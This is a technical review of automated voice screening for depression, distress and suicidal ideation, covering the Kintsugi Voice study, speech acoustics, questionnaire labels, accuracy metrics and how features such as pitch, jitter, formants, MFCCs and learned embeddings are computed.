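# Voice Features as Markers of Depression, Distress and Suicidal Ideation: What the Evidence Supports for Automated Screening

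## What a voice screening tool does and what it tries to detect

A voice screening tool is software that estimates from a recording of a person's speech whether they are depressed, distressed or thinking of suicide. It relies mostly on how the person sounds. Its inputs include prosody (the melody, loudness and timing of speech), the steadiness of the vocal folds, the movements of the tongue and lips, and the spread of sound energy across frequencies. Some tools also transcribe the speech and analyse the words.

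Psychiatrists linked speech to depression long before screening software existed. In 1921, the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin wrote that depressed patients speak "in a low voice, slowly, hesitatingly, monotonously". *Depression Markers in Speech* (Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli, 2026) quotes this passage as the start of the field. Clinicians still listen for tone and pace during an interview. A screening tool gives the voice a numerical score, and can do so for people no clinician has met.

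### One recording, from microphone to clinician

Kintsugi Voice is a useful worked example because its developers published most of the steps. Its maker, the Californian company Kintsugi, has since announced that it is closing its commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited volunteers in the United States and Canada through social media. Three of the five authors worked for the company. Each volunteer filled in a depression questionnaire and then answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, at home, into their own device. Of roughly 21,500 people who otherwise qualified, 6,574 (nearly a third) sent audio that the team could not use, which left 14,898.

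The software next converts the sound into features, which are numbers that describe the recording. According to the study's technical appendix, *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), it computed a spectrogram (the energy in 40 frequency bands, moment by moment) and 20 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, which summarise the spectral envelope, the smooth outline of how sound energy spreads across frequencies. It added a learned embedding of 1,024 numbers, produced by Meta's neural network data2vec instead of by a formula, and 512 numbers from a program that researchers normally use to tell one speaker from another. The software then compressed all of these features into 1,024 values.

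Those values went into a classifier, in this case a small neural network with four layers. The developers trained it on 10,442 of the volunteers, adjusting it until its output matched as closely as possible whether each person had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. The questionnaire result is the reference label, which is the answer the classifier is trained to reproduce. The developers kept the other 4,456 people for evaluation.

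The classifier gave each new recording a score between 0 and 1. The tool reported signs of depression if the score was above 0.5631 and no signs if it was below 0.4449. It recommended further evaluation for the 920 people whose scores fell in between, about a fifth of the evaluation group, and left the judgement to a clinician.

The clinician decides how to respond to the tool's result. In the slides *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi describes its software running in the background of a telehealth call and giving the clinician "a gentle cue" to explore further. The cue doesn't include the reason for it. If a cheap microphone slightly changes the voice features, the score may move from 0.55 to 0.57, and the clinician sees only that the message has changed.

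### How people produce speech

Source-filter theory, the standard account of the voice, treats speech as the product of two physical systems. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (Fitch, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first, called the source, produces sound. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two small folds of tissue in the larynx, vibrate and collide. The gap between them opens and closes rapidly, releasing a train of air puffs. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency (F0), about 80 to 300 hertz in ordinary adult speech, which listeners hear as pitch. The puffs also carry energy at whole-number multiples of F0, called harmonics, so a voice at 100 hertz has harmonics at 200, 300, 400 hertz and so on. Turbulent air adds some noise, which is easy to hear in a breathy voice.

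The vocal folds never vibrate with perfect regularity. Jitter is the variation in length from one cycle to the next, and shimmer is the variation in amplitude. Jitter, shimmer and the balance between harmonics and noise all measure how stable the vibration is.

The sound then travels through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), which acts as a filter. The air inside it resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, and lets through the harmonics near them while damping the rest. A plain tube closed at the larynx and open at the lips resonates at odd multiples of the speed of sound divided by four times its length. For a tube 17.5 centimetres long, with sound travelling at 350 metres per second, the first three resonances are 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. Speakers make different vowels by moving the tongue, jaw and lips, which shifts the formants away from these values. The first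 two formants are far apart in "beet" and close together in "bought". A vocal tract that is 10% longer has formants about 10% lower, whatever the speaker's mood.

Source and filter are largely independent. Breathing a mixture of helium and oxygen raises a speaker's formants, because sound travels faster in the lighter gas, but the vocal folds keep vibrating at the same rate. Researchers can therefore treat jitter as evidence about the larynx and formants as evidence about the articulators. MFCCs are harder to interpret because the spectral envelope they describe reflects the larynx, the vocal tract and the recording equipment.

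### Why depression might change the voice

Researchers have proposed several routes from depression to the sound of speech. All of them are hypotheses.

The most common hypothesis about why depression changes the voice involves psychomotor retardation, the slowing of movement and thought that accompanies some depressions. Speech requires fast, well-timed movements, so this slowing should stretch syllables, lengthen pauses and narrow the range of pitch. In line with this hypothesis, DeSouza, Robin and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression*, note that early clinicians heard slow, monotonous speech most consistently in melancholic and psychotic depression, the forms in which psychomotor retardation is characteristic. Altalhi and colleagues start from the related hypothesis that if depression disturbs motor coordination, the tongue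 and lips should follow measurably different paths over time, even when their average speed is normal.

*Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression* proposes that depression alters the nervous system's control of muscles, breathing and saliva, which tightens the vocal folds, makes articulation less precise and reduces variation in pitch. Flattened affect, a reduced outward expression of emotion, could also remove melody and emphasis from speech without any change in the muscles. Slower thinking could lengthen pauses because the speaker needs more time to find the next word.

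These explanations are loose enough to fit almost any result. DeSouza and colleagues attribute raised jitter and shimmer to tension in the muscles of the larynx. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, attribute the same irregularity to low physiological arousal and poor coordination of those muscles. Muscle tension and low arousal are quite different bodily states, and we cannot tell from a jitter value which of them, if either, produced it.

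Depression also varies too much from person to person for one mechanism to cover it. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* (Ettore, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,490 combinations of symptoms meet the criteria, including opposites such as slowing in one patient and agitation in another. A classifier that responds to slow speech would probably miss the agitated patient. It could also flag people who are not depressed, because slow or hesitant speech has many other causes, including dementia.

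### The conditions a tool might be detecting

Depression, distress and suicide risk differ greatly, but vendors and researchers often treat them as if one measurement served for all three. In *Depression*, the World Health Organization (WHO) defines a depressive episode as low mood or loss of pleasure that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and separates it from ordinary changes of mood. Distress is a broader term for emotional suffering from any cause, and it is not a diagnosis. Some developers target it deliberately, as with the tool evaluated in *Digital Content-Free Speech Analysis Tool to Measure Affective Distress in Mental Health* (Tonn, Seule and colleagues, 2022). Acute stress is the body's short-lived reaction to a demand or threat, such as an exam or an argument, and it can pass within the hour. DeSouza and colleagues note that MFCCs can identify stressed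 speakers as well as depressed ones, and call for research to separate the two.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distinguishes suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide in *Definitions*. Suicidal ideation is "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide". A suicide attempt is a non-fatal, self-directed and potentially injurious act with intent to die, whether or not it causes injury. Suicide is a death that results from a self-directed act with intent to die. Most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, so a tool that detected ideation perfectly would still be a poor predictor of deaths. Depression overlaps with all three but is not equivalent to any of them. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people with depression are 20 times more likely than the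 general population to die by suicide, but the great majority of people with depression do not die this way.

Screening tests many people, most of whom have not asked for help, to find those who need a closer look. Diagnosis determines what is wrong with one person, usually through a clinical interview, and has to rule out alternatives. Ettore and colleagues report that about 20% of people in a depressive episode are diagnosed with major depression when they actually have bipolar disorder, for which the wrong treatment can trigger mania. A yes-or-no depression score does not distinguish between these conditions. Mazur and colleagues describe their tool as an aid to clinicians, unsuitable as a standalone test for either screening or diagnosis.

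Monitoring compares a person's voice with their own earlier recordings. In some ways this is the easier problem, because the speaker's anatomy and accent don't change. But it needs evidence from repeated recordings, and *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes existing research as mostly cross-sectional, meaning it compares different people at a single moment.

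### The questionnaires behind the labels

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) is a self-report form about how often nine symptoms have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0, "not at all", to 3, "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. The PHQ-8 is the same form without the ninth question, about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so its maximum is 24. The BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory), also self-report, has 21 questions and a maximum score of 63.

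The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a classifier trained only on PHQ-8 scores has labels that contain no information about suicidal thoughts. Even a PHQ-9 total contains very little, since a person can reach 10 while answering "not at all" to the ninth question, or stay below 10 while answering "nearly every day".

A PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 score of 10 conventionally marks the start of moderate depression, and researchers commonly use it to split people into "depressed" and "not depressed". The score measures symptoms and is not a diagnosis. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 88% each, so the questionnaire itself misclassifies about one person in eight. The cut-off also gives opposite labels to people who score 9 and 10, though they may differ on only one answer. Some of the voice tool's errors involved such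 borderline scores, since half of the people it wrongly flagged had scored 7 or more. But half of the people it missed had scored 13 or more, so borderline scores do not explain all of its errors.

One of the nine questions on the PHQ-9 asks about moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed. This question accounts for a small part of any link between slow speech and PHQ-9 scores.

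### Counting right and wrong answers

The published percentages for Kintsugi Voice cover the 3,536 people who received a definite answer, and they are enough to calculate the approximate counts.

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 1,150 | 510 | 1,660 |
| Cleared by the tool | 463 | 1,413 | 1,876 |
| Total | 1,613 | 1,923 | 3,536 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the test flags, here 1,150 of 1,613 (71.3%). Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag, here 1,413 of 1,923 (73.5%). Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 1,150 of 1,660 (69.3%). It depends heavily on how common the condition is, and nearly 46% of the people in this table scored 10 or more, far above the rate in an ordinary population.

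The table excludes the 920 people in the middle band. Leaving out the cases nearest the threshold generally makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they would if the tool classified everyone, so a buyer should ask for the size of the middle band as well as the accuracy.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen affected person scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every affected person scores higher than every unaffected one. *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 for depression, from a system that uses both voice and words. In about 84 of every 100 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, the depressed person had the higher score. An AUC does not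 show how many people a clinic would wrongly flag, because that depends on where the clinic sets the threshold.

### The case for voice and the claim of objectivity

The practical argument for voice screening is strong. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits in the United States. Psychiatrists are also scarce. Maran and colleagues report roughly nine per 100,000 people in richer countries and as few as one per ten million in poorer ones. A voice recording needs only a phone, takes under a minute and costs little to repeat. Patients can make one at home between appointments, when a relapse might otherwise go unnoticed.

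Advocates also argue that voice screening relies less on what people choose to disclose. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* gives the example of people who misreport their symptoms on a questionnaire to protect their salary or career. Maran and colleagues argue that acoustic features are harder to manipulate deliberately than questionnaire answers, because depression disrupts the motor processes behind speech. This reasoning can easily lead to calling voice an objective measure, and Kintsugi hopes in its slides that checking mental health could become "as routine as checking blood pressure".

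The word "objective" covers two different claims. Software can measure F0 or pause length without anyone's opinion entering into it. The step from those measurements to "depressed" is another matter, because the developers fitted it to labels, and the labels are mostly people's own accounts of themselves. Maran and colleagues found that 51 of the 105 studies they reviewed took the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 as the truth. Altalhi and colleagues likewise observe that most past work used volunteers with questionnaire scores instead of patients with a clinical diagnosis. (Their own data, the Androids Corpus, includes 64 speakers whom psychiatrists had diagnosed. A psychiatrist's diagnosis also rests partly on what the patient chooses to say.)

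If people misjudge their symptoms at random, a classifier trained on thousands of them can average out much of the error, but systematic under-reporting does not average out. The model card for Kintsugi's open-source *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, by Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, lists under-reporting by older adults as one reason better screening is needed, yet the model's own labels come from questionnaires. If many older people in the training data were depressed but denied it, the developers would have trained the model to classify their voices as healthy, and a test against the same questionnaire would count each of these misses as a correct answer.

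Studies of this design therefore do not yet directly support the disclosure argument. Mazur and colleagues paid their volunteers five dollars, did not ask for their names and had no say over their jobs, so few of them had much reason to hide anything. To find out whether a voice tool detects depression in people who conceal it, researchers would have to record people who have a reason to conceal it and establish their condition without relying on the same form.

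## Measuring pitch, stability, articulation and spectral shape

Voice measurements depend heavily on the method chosen to compute each feature. Two established programs can analyse the same steady, slightly noisy vowel and give jitter values that differ by a factor of 30.

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. Because speech changes constantly, software divides the list into overlapping frames and treats the voice as steady within each one. Frames are usually 20 to 60 milliseconds long and start 10 milliseconds apart, so a minute of speech yields about 6,000 values of each feature. The software then reduces these values to summary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, and many classifiers use only the summaries.

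Researchers in this field often use two free programs: Praat, which phoneticians use, and openSMILE, which is more common in machine learning. They often combine the two. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice*, for instance, used Praat for F0, jitter and shimmer, and openSMILE for formants and MFCCs.

### Pitch

Praat estimates F0 by autocorrelation, which measures how closely a waveform matches a delayed copy of itself. For a delay τ, the similarity is

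r(τ) = Σ x(t) x(t + τ) / Σ x(t)²

where x(t) is the air pressure at time t. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated sound gives a value near 0. If the vocal folds repeat their cycle every 10 milliseconds, r peaks at a delay of 10 milliseconds, and F0 is 1 / 0.010 = 100 hertz.

Real speech produces several autocorrelation peaks. The procedure in Praat's *pitch analysis by raw autocorrelation* begins with a frame long enough to hold three cycles of the lowest pitch allowed, or 40 milliseconds for a floor of 75 hertz. The program fades the frame in and out. This lowers the measured similarity at long delays, so the program divides the result by the autocorrelation of the fading curve. It keeps about 15 candidates per frame, including the possibility that the vocal folds are not vibrating, and then picks a path through successive frames that avoids sudden leaps in pitch.

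The typical mistake is an octave error, a reading of half or double the true pitch. A voice at 200 hertz repeats every 5 milliseconds, so it also repeats every 10 milliseconds. A little background noise can make the match at 10 milliseconds slightly better, and the program then reports 100 hertz. Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* also describes upward errors: a voice at 150 hertz whose first formant is at 450 hertz, three times as high, is sometimes measured as 450 hertz. Since 2023, Praat's recommended method has weakened the higher frequencies before the autocorrelation. This cut large errors more than threefold on a database that included direct recordings of vocal-fold contact.

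openSMILE looks for F0 in the spectrum instead. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*, describe how it takes each candidate pitch and adds up the energy at 15 multiples of that frequency, giving each multiple 85% of the weight of the one before. A voice at 200 hertz has energy at 200, 400 and 600 hertz. The candidate 200 collects these with weights of 1, 0.85 and 0.72. The candidate 100 collects the same energy as its second, fourth and sixth multiples, with weights of 0.85, 0.61 and 0.44, so it loses.

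Listeners hear pitch in ratios, so researchers usually convert hertz to semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys:

semitones = 12 log₂(f / ref)

When pitch variation is measured in hertz, a high voice looks more variable than a low one speaking the same melody. A rise of 20 hertz is 3.2 semitones for a speaker starting at 100 hertz (12 log₂(120/100) = 3.2), but only 1.7 semitones for one starting at 200 hertz. Using the standard deviation of pitch in semitones avoids this problem, and listeners hear a low value as monotony.

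Octave errors can inflate the standard deviation of pitch. Suppose a speaker's pitch has a standard deviation of 2 semitones and the program places 2% of the frames an octave (12 semitones) too low. The standard deviation rises to 2.6, so a flat voice appears 30% more varied in pitch than it is. The distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles barely changes, which makes it a safer measure of pitch range.

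### Timing and loudness

Speech rate is the number of syllables divided by the total time. Articulation rate is the number of syllables divided by the time left after removing pauses, and pause share is the fraction of the recording taken up by pauses. A person who says 90 syllables in 30 seconds, including 12 seconds of pauses, has a speech rate of 3.0 syllables per second, an articulation rate of 5.0 and a pause share of 40%. Someone who says 90 syllables in the same time with only 3 seconds of pauses has the same speech rate, but an articulation rate of 3.3 and a pause share of 10%. A tool that reports only speech rate cannot distinguish the two speakers, even though the first would sound hesitant and the second slow.

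Whether a silence counts as a pause depends on the detector's settings. Menne and colleagues used Silero, a neural network that estimates the probability of speech from moment to moment, and counted a pause when the probability stayed below 0.5 for at least 100 milliseconds. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) used the same detector to isolate silence, but with a threshold of 0.8 and a minimum of 50 milliseconds. The lips often close for more than 50 milliseconds to make an ordinary "p", so with this minimum, consonants can be counted as pauses.

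Eyben and colleagues propose a feature set that does not use a speech detector. It treats every stretch without vocal-fold vibration as an approximate pause, with no minimum length, so the "s" sounds in "sister" count as pauses. It also approximates the syllable rate by the number of unbroken voiced stretches per second, so "banana", which has three syllables, can easily count as one.

Chowdhury and Romero (2025), in *Can We Trust Machine Learning?*, show how wrong an unchecked timing feature can be. They analysed the same recordings of 29 adolescents, 14 of them autistic, with openSMILE and Praat. The openSMILE measurements gave an average of 5.8 syllables per second, and the Praat measurements gave 54, which no human can produce. The gap comes at least partly from how they calculated the rate with each program. For openSMILE, they estimated syllables from the number of voiced stretches.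 For Praat, they counted peaks of intensity and divided by the voiced time, a calculation that clipped or wrongly cut audio can easily distort. They could still run a classifier on both sets of measurements, because classifiers accept physically impossible values.

To measure loudness, openSMILE splits the sound into 26 frequency bands, weights them by the ear's sensitivity, takes the cube root of each to imitate hearing, and adds up the results. Doubling the energy in every band therefore raises loudness by only 26%. Speech that varies little in loudness sounds subdued or flat. Average loudness is much less informative because it also rises when the speaker leans towards the microphone.

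### Vocal-fold stability

The basic formula for jitter divides the average change in length from one vocal-fold cycle to the next by the average length:

jitter = mean of |Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁| / mean of Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the length of cycle i. Take five cycles of 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.2 milliseconds. The four changes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds, with a mean of 0.15. The mean cycle length is 8.04 milliseconds, so jitter is 0.15 / 8.04 = 1.9%. A listener hears high jitter as a rough or shaky voice. Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter* gives 1.04% as the threshold for a disordered voice in MDVP, a program for voice analysis, and suggests that the correct threshold is probably lower. By that standard 1.9% is clearly abnormal.

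The same page lists five definitions of jitter. One of them, relative average perturbation, compares each cycle with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Another uses the differences between successive differences. For the five cycles above, the first gives 1.0% and the second 2.9%, so a jitter value is nearly useless for comparison unless its formula is named.

The definitions of jitter differ most when pitch is changing. If a speaker's F0 rises smoothly from 125 to 150 hertz in a fifth of a second, as it might at the end of a question, each cycle is about 0.05 milliseconds shorter than the last. The basic formula then gives a jitter of roughly 0.7%, even if the vocal folds are vibrating steadily. Relative average perturbation is almost zero, because the length of each cycle is midway between those of its neighbours. This is one reason why Praat's manual and Aalto University's *jitter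 and shimmer* both recommend long, sustained vowels. Screening tools mostly analyse ordinary speech, where intonation raises the basic measure, so a livelier speaker may appear to have less stable vocal folds.

The recording's sampling rate also limits how precisely jitter can be measured. At 16,000 samples per second, one sample lasts 0.0625 milliseconds, or 0.8% of an 8-millisecond cycle. If a perfectly regular voice has a cycle of exactly 128.5 samples, a program that can only place cycle boundaries on whole samples measures alternating cycles of 128 and 129 samples and reports a jitter of 0.8% instead of zero. A tutorial from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, shows this effect in an example frame where every deviation is either zero or 0.78% of a cycle. The remedy is interpolation, which fits a smooth curve through the samples and finds the boundary between them. Interpolation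 is essential at lower rates. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* used recordings at 11,025 samples per second, where one sample is 1.1% of the same cycle.

Noise also affects each program's jitter measurements differently. In Praat's *Voice 5. Comparison with other programs*, a synthetic vowel with perfectly regular cycles gives less than 0.01% jitter in both Praat and MDVP. With 1% white noise added, which the manual describes as quite usual, jitter rises to 0.02% in Praat and 0.6% in MDVP. MDVP measures the time from one cycle's highest peak to the next, and noise easily moves a single peak. Praat matches the waveforms of whole cycles, which averages out most of the noise. openSMILE also matches waveforms.

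Shimmer applies the jitter formula to the amplitude of each cycle. For amplitudes of 1.00, 0.95, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, the average change between consecutive cycles is 0.045 and the mean amplitude is 0.99, which gives a shimmer of 4.5%. A voice with high shimmer sounds crackly or hoarse.

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the part of the sound that repeats with the part that does not. Its usual formula reuses the autocorrelation at a delay of one cycle, T₀:

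HNR = 10 log₁₀ [ r(T₀) / (1 − r(T₀)) ]

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the energy in a recording that repeats from one vocal cycle to the next with the energy that does not. HNR is 20 decibels when 99% of the energy repeats, 9.5 decibels at 90%, and zero at 50%. Breathy and raspy voices have a low HNR. But HNR does not isolate breathiness, because anything that makes one cycle differ from the next lowers it, including jitter, shimmer and background noise such as a refrigerator's hum.

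All three measures depend on the pitch tracker finding a cycle. By default, Praat treats a frame as unvoiced if less than 45% of its energy is periodic. Its manual advises a much lower threshold for some pathological voices so that irregular stretches still get a pitch value. At the default setting, the roughest moments of a rough voice may be left out of the average, making the voice appear more stable than it sounds.

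### Articulation stability

To find formants, most programs use linear prediction, which estimates each sample as a weighted sum of the samples just before it:

x̂(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + a₂x(n − 2) + … + aₚx(n − p)

The air in the vocal tract rings after each puff from the larynx, rather as a glass rings after a tap, and this ringing makes the waveform partly predictable. The program chooses the weights that predict best, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and solves for its roots. Each resonance appears as a pair of complex roots. If a root lies at distance R from the origin and at angle θ, and the recording has fs samples per second, then

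frequency = θ fs / 2π and bandwidth = −(fs / π) ln R

At 10,000 samples per second, an angle of 0.314 and a distance of 0.97 give a formant at 500 hertz with a bandwidth of 97 hertz. A narrower bandwidth means a sharper resonance that rings longer.

Formants are hard to measure accurately. The harmonics of a voice at 250 hertz are 250 hertz apart, so the recording contains little information about where a resonance peaks between them, and the estimate tends to shift towards the nearest harmonic. Eyben and colleagues note that many large automatic feature sets leave formants out because programs cannot extract them reliably.

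Vowel space measures how far apart a speaker's vowels are. Researchers plot the first two formants (F1 and F2) of the vowels in "beet", "father" and "boot" and compute the area of the triangle they form. If F1 and F2 are 300 and 2,300 hertz for "beet", 750 and 1,200 for "father", and 300 and 900 for "boot", the area is 315,000 square hertz. If every vowel moves a fifth of the way towards the centre of the triangle, the area falls by 36% and the speech sounds mumbled.

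The calculation requires knowing which vowel the person said. Automatic feature sets usually skip that step and average F1 and F2 over all voiced speech, so the result depends on the speaker's words as well as their tongue position. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* dealt with this by having every patient read the same short Japanese phrases, including a list of the vowels, and by counting each feature separately for each phrase.

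The meaning of formant variation also depends on the speaking task. The articulators should stay still during a held "ah", so a small standard deviation indicates steady control. In conversation they should be moving, and the same result suggests that the speaker is barely opening their mouth. A report that "articulation was more stable" could therefore describe good control or slurred speech.

Repeated syllables give a cleaner measure of steadiness than free speech does. In the same study, patients also said "pa-ta-ka" as quickly as they could for five seconds, which uses the lips, the front of the tongue and the back of the tongue in turn. An analyst can measure the intervals between syllables and divide their standard deviation by their mean. Intervals of 160, 170, 150, 165 and 155 milliseconds correspond to 6.25 syllables per second with a variation of about 5%. A higher percentage sounds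 like stumbling. Patients don't perform this task in an ordinary telehealth call, so a tool running in the background has to rely on the less certain measures from free speech.

Authors often mix articulation stability with vocal-fold stability. Eyben and colleagues classify jitter and formants as "frequency related" parameters and shimmer as an energy parameter, as do Menne and colleagues. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* puts jitter, shimmer and HNR under prosody. These categories reflect the features' units or the software used, so a finding about "frequency features" may concern the larynx, the tongue or both. *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* (2024) groups features by anatomy, with jitter, shimmer and HNR under voice quality and formants under articulation. Buyers should ask which features a product uses to measure "vocal stability".

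### The spectral envelope

The simplest measures of spectral shape compare low frequencies with high ones. Spectral slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits energy, in decibels, against frequency within a chosen band. The alpha ratio is the energy between 50 and 1,000 hertz divided by the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 hertz. The Hammarberg index compares the strongest peak below 2,000 hertz with the strongest peak between 2,000 and 5,000 hertz. A voice sounds mellow or muffled when its energy drops steeply as frequency rises, and bright or tense when its high frequencies are strong.

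Even the direction of these measures needs checking. Eyben and colleagues define the alpha ratio as low-frequency energy divided by high-frequency energy, so a muffled voice has a high ratio. Menne and colleagues describe a higher alpha ratio as sounding clearer and more energised, which would be right if the fraction were inverted. Someone comparing two studies could easily mistake agreement for contradiction.

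MFCCs describe the whole envelope in a few numbers. The software takes a frame of about 25 milliseconds and multiplies it by a window, a curve that fades the edges so that the abrupt cuts don't create false frequencies. A Fourier transform then gives the energy at each frequency. Next, the software adds up the energy in overlapping bands spaced along the mel scale, which approximates how listeners judge distances in pitch. A common formula is

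mel = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz covers only 24, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. openSMILE uses 26 bands between 20 and 8,000 hertz.

The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The vocal tract multiplies the spectrum coming from the larynx, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition. Finally, a cosine transform compares the list of log energies L(b), for bands b = 1 to B, with a series of waves:

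c(n) = Σ L(b) cos[πn(b − ½) / B]

For example, if four bands have log energies of 8, 6, 4 and 2, then c(1) = 6.3 and c(2) = 0. If all four are 5, both coefficients are zero. The first coefficient therefore measures overall tilt, much as spectral slope does, and the second compares the two ends of the spectrum with the middle. Higher coefficients measure finer ripples in the spectrum, which mostly reflect the particular speech sound. Adding 3 to every band, as a simple increase in recording volume would, leaves both coefficients unchanged, but a microphone that favours high frequencies changes them in the same way as a brighter voice.

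MFCCs beyond the first or second are hard to relate to what a listener would hear. *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* found a difference in the fourth MFCC between people at low and high risk, but described it as "hard to interpret phonetically" and perhaps a result of the words people chose. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* used coefficients up to the twelfth.

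### Standard feature sets

By the early 2010s, research teams were computing thousands of features in slightly different ways, so they could not compare results. Speech scientists and engineers met in Geneva in 2013 to agree on a short list. They chose features that had a plausible link to the physiology of the voice, had worked in earlier studies and made theoretical sense. The extended version, eGeMAPS, takes 25 frame-by-frame measurements and summarises them in 88 numbers. The features are grouped below by what they measure.

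| Family | Contents of eGeMAPS | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Mean, variation, percentiles and slopes of F0 | 10 |
| Loudness | The same statistics for loudness, plus overall sound level | 11 |
| Timing | Voiced and unvoiced stretches, loudness peaks per second | 6 |
| Vocal-fold stability | Jitter, shimmer, HNR | 6 |
| Articulation | Frequencies and bandwidths of F1 to F3 | 12 |
| Spectral shape | Slopes, energy ratios, harmonic and formant levels, MFCCs 1 to 4, change between frames | 43 |

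Nearly half of the features describe spectral shape, the family most directly exposed to the recording equipment. Only six describe vocal-fold stability.

Studies that use a standard feature set also inherit its quirks. eGeMAPS measures pitch in semitones above 27.5 hertz, which places a voice at 100 hertz at 22.4 semitones and one at 200 hertz at 34.4. It then expresses pitch variation as the standard deviation divided by this mean. If both speakers have a standard deviation of 3 semitones, they score 0.13 and 0.09, so the higher voice appears about a third less varied. Dividing by the mean brings back the dependence on pitch height that semitones were supposed to remove, and could lead a classifier to mistake female voices for monotonous ones. The eGeMAPS percentile range avoids this problem because it is in semitones and is not divided by the mean.

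The ComParE feature set, named after a series of research competitions, is much larger. According to Gitpedia's *opensmile python*, it takes 65 measurements per frame, adds the rate of change of each, and applies statistics to these to produce 6,373 features. Eyben and colleagues compared eGeMAPS and ComParE on recognising emotion in speech and song. Averaged over five collections of recordings, with the two classes weighted equally, eGeMAPS classified 79.7% of cases correctly for arousal (how activated the speaker is) and ComParE 78.0%. For valence (whether the emotion is pleasant), the figures were 66.4% and 67.2%. When the team tuned the classifier separately for each collection, the larger sets usually performed better.

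These tests involved emotions, many of them acted, so they are weak evidence of which set is better for depression. The larger set, ComParE, warrants caution because it has so many features. DAIC-WOZ, the public collection of interviews behind many depression classifiers, has 189 recordings, or about one for every 34 of ComParE's 6,373 features. If none of those features were related to depression, about 319 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance, compared with four or five of the 88 in the smaller set. Eyben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which large sets performed better than small ones when the training and test recordings came from the same dataset, but worse when the test recordings came from a different one.

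Studies that use a standard feature set still need to report their settings. Chowdhury and Romero compared the programs on five basic features and found significant differences between them on all five. Several differences between boys and girls were significant only in the Praat measurements.

### Learned embeddings

Unlike the features so far, which a person chose to measure, a learned embedding comes from a neural network trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained their network on up to 53,200 hours of recordings from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks. The first part of the network converts the raw waveform into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds, each computed from a 25-millisecond stretch of sound. The second part, a transformer with 12 or 24 layers, adjusts each list using the whole recording.

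Training works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The developers hide about half of the time steps, in gaps averaging 0.3 seconds, and the network has to pick out the sound that belongs in each gap from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong ones come from other hidden moments of the same recording. For the network's output c and the correct candidate q, the training procedure minimises

−log [ exp(sim(c, q) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / 0.1) ]

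where sim measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q′. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. To do better, the network has to pick up regularities of speech, including how sounds follow one another. Nobody tells it about formants, or about depression.

A developer can then use the trained network as a feature extractor. Each 20-millisecond step yields 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger, so 30 seconds of speech produces over a million. The usual way to shrink them is mean pooling, which *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) applies to WavLM, a similar network:

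h̄ = (1/F) Σ h(f)

where h(f) is the list for frame f and F is the number of frames. The average keeps the length of the list and discards the order of the frames. The developer must also choose a layer. The same work got its best depression result from layer 8 of the smaller WavLM, while an earlier study it cites had found layer 6 strongest.

An embedding can capture patterns that no one thought to define, such as a particular way of trailing off at the end of a sentence. But the individual numbers in it have no units or names. If a tool flags a patient because of pause length, a clinician can listen to the recording and judge whether the pauses are really long, but they can't check the numbers in an embedding this way.

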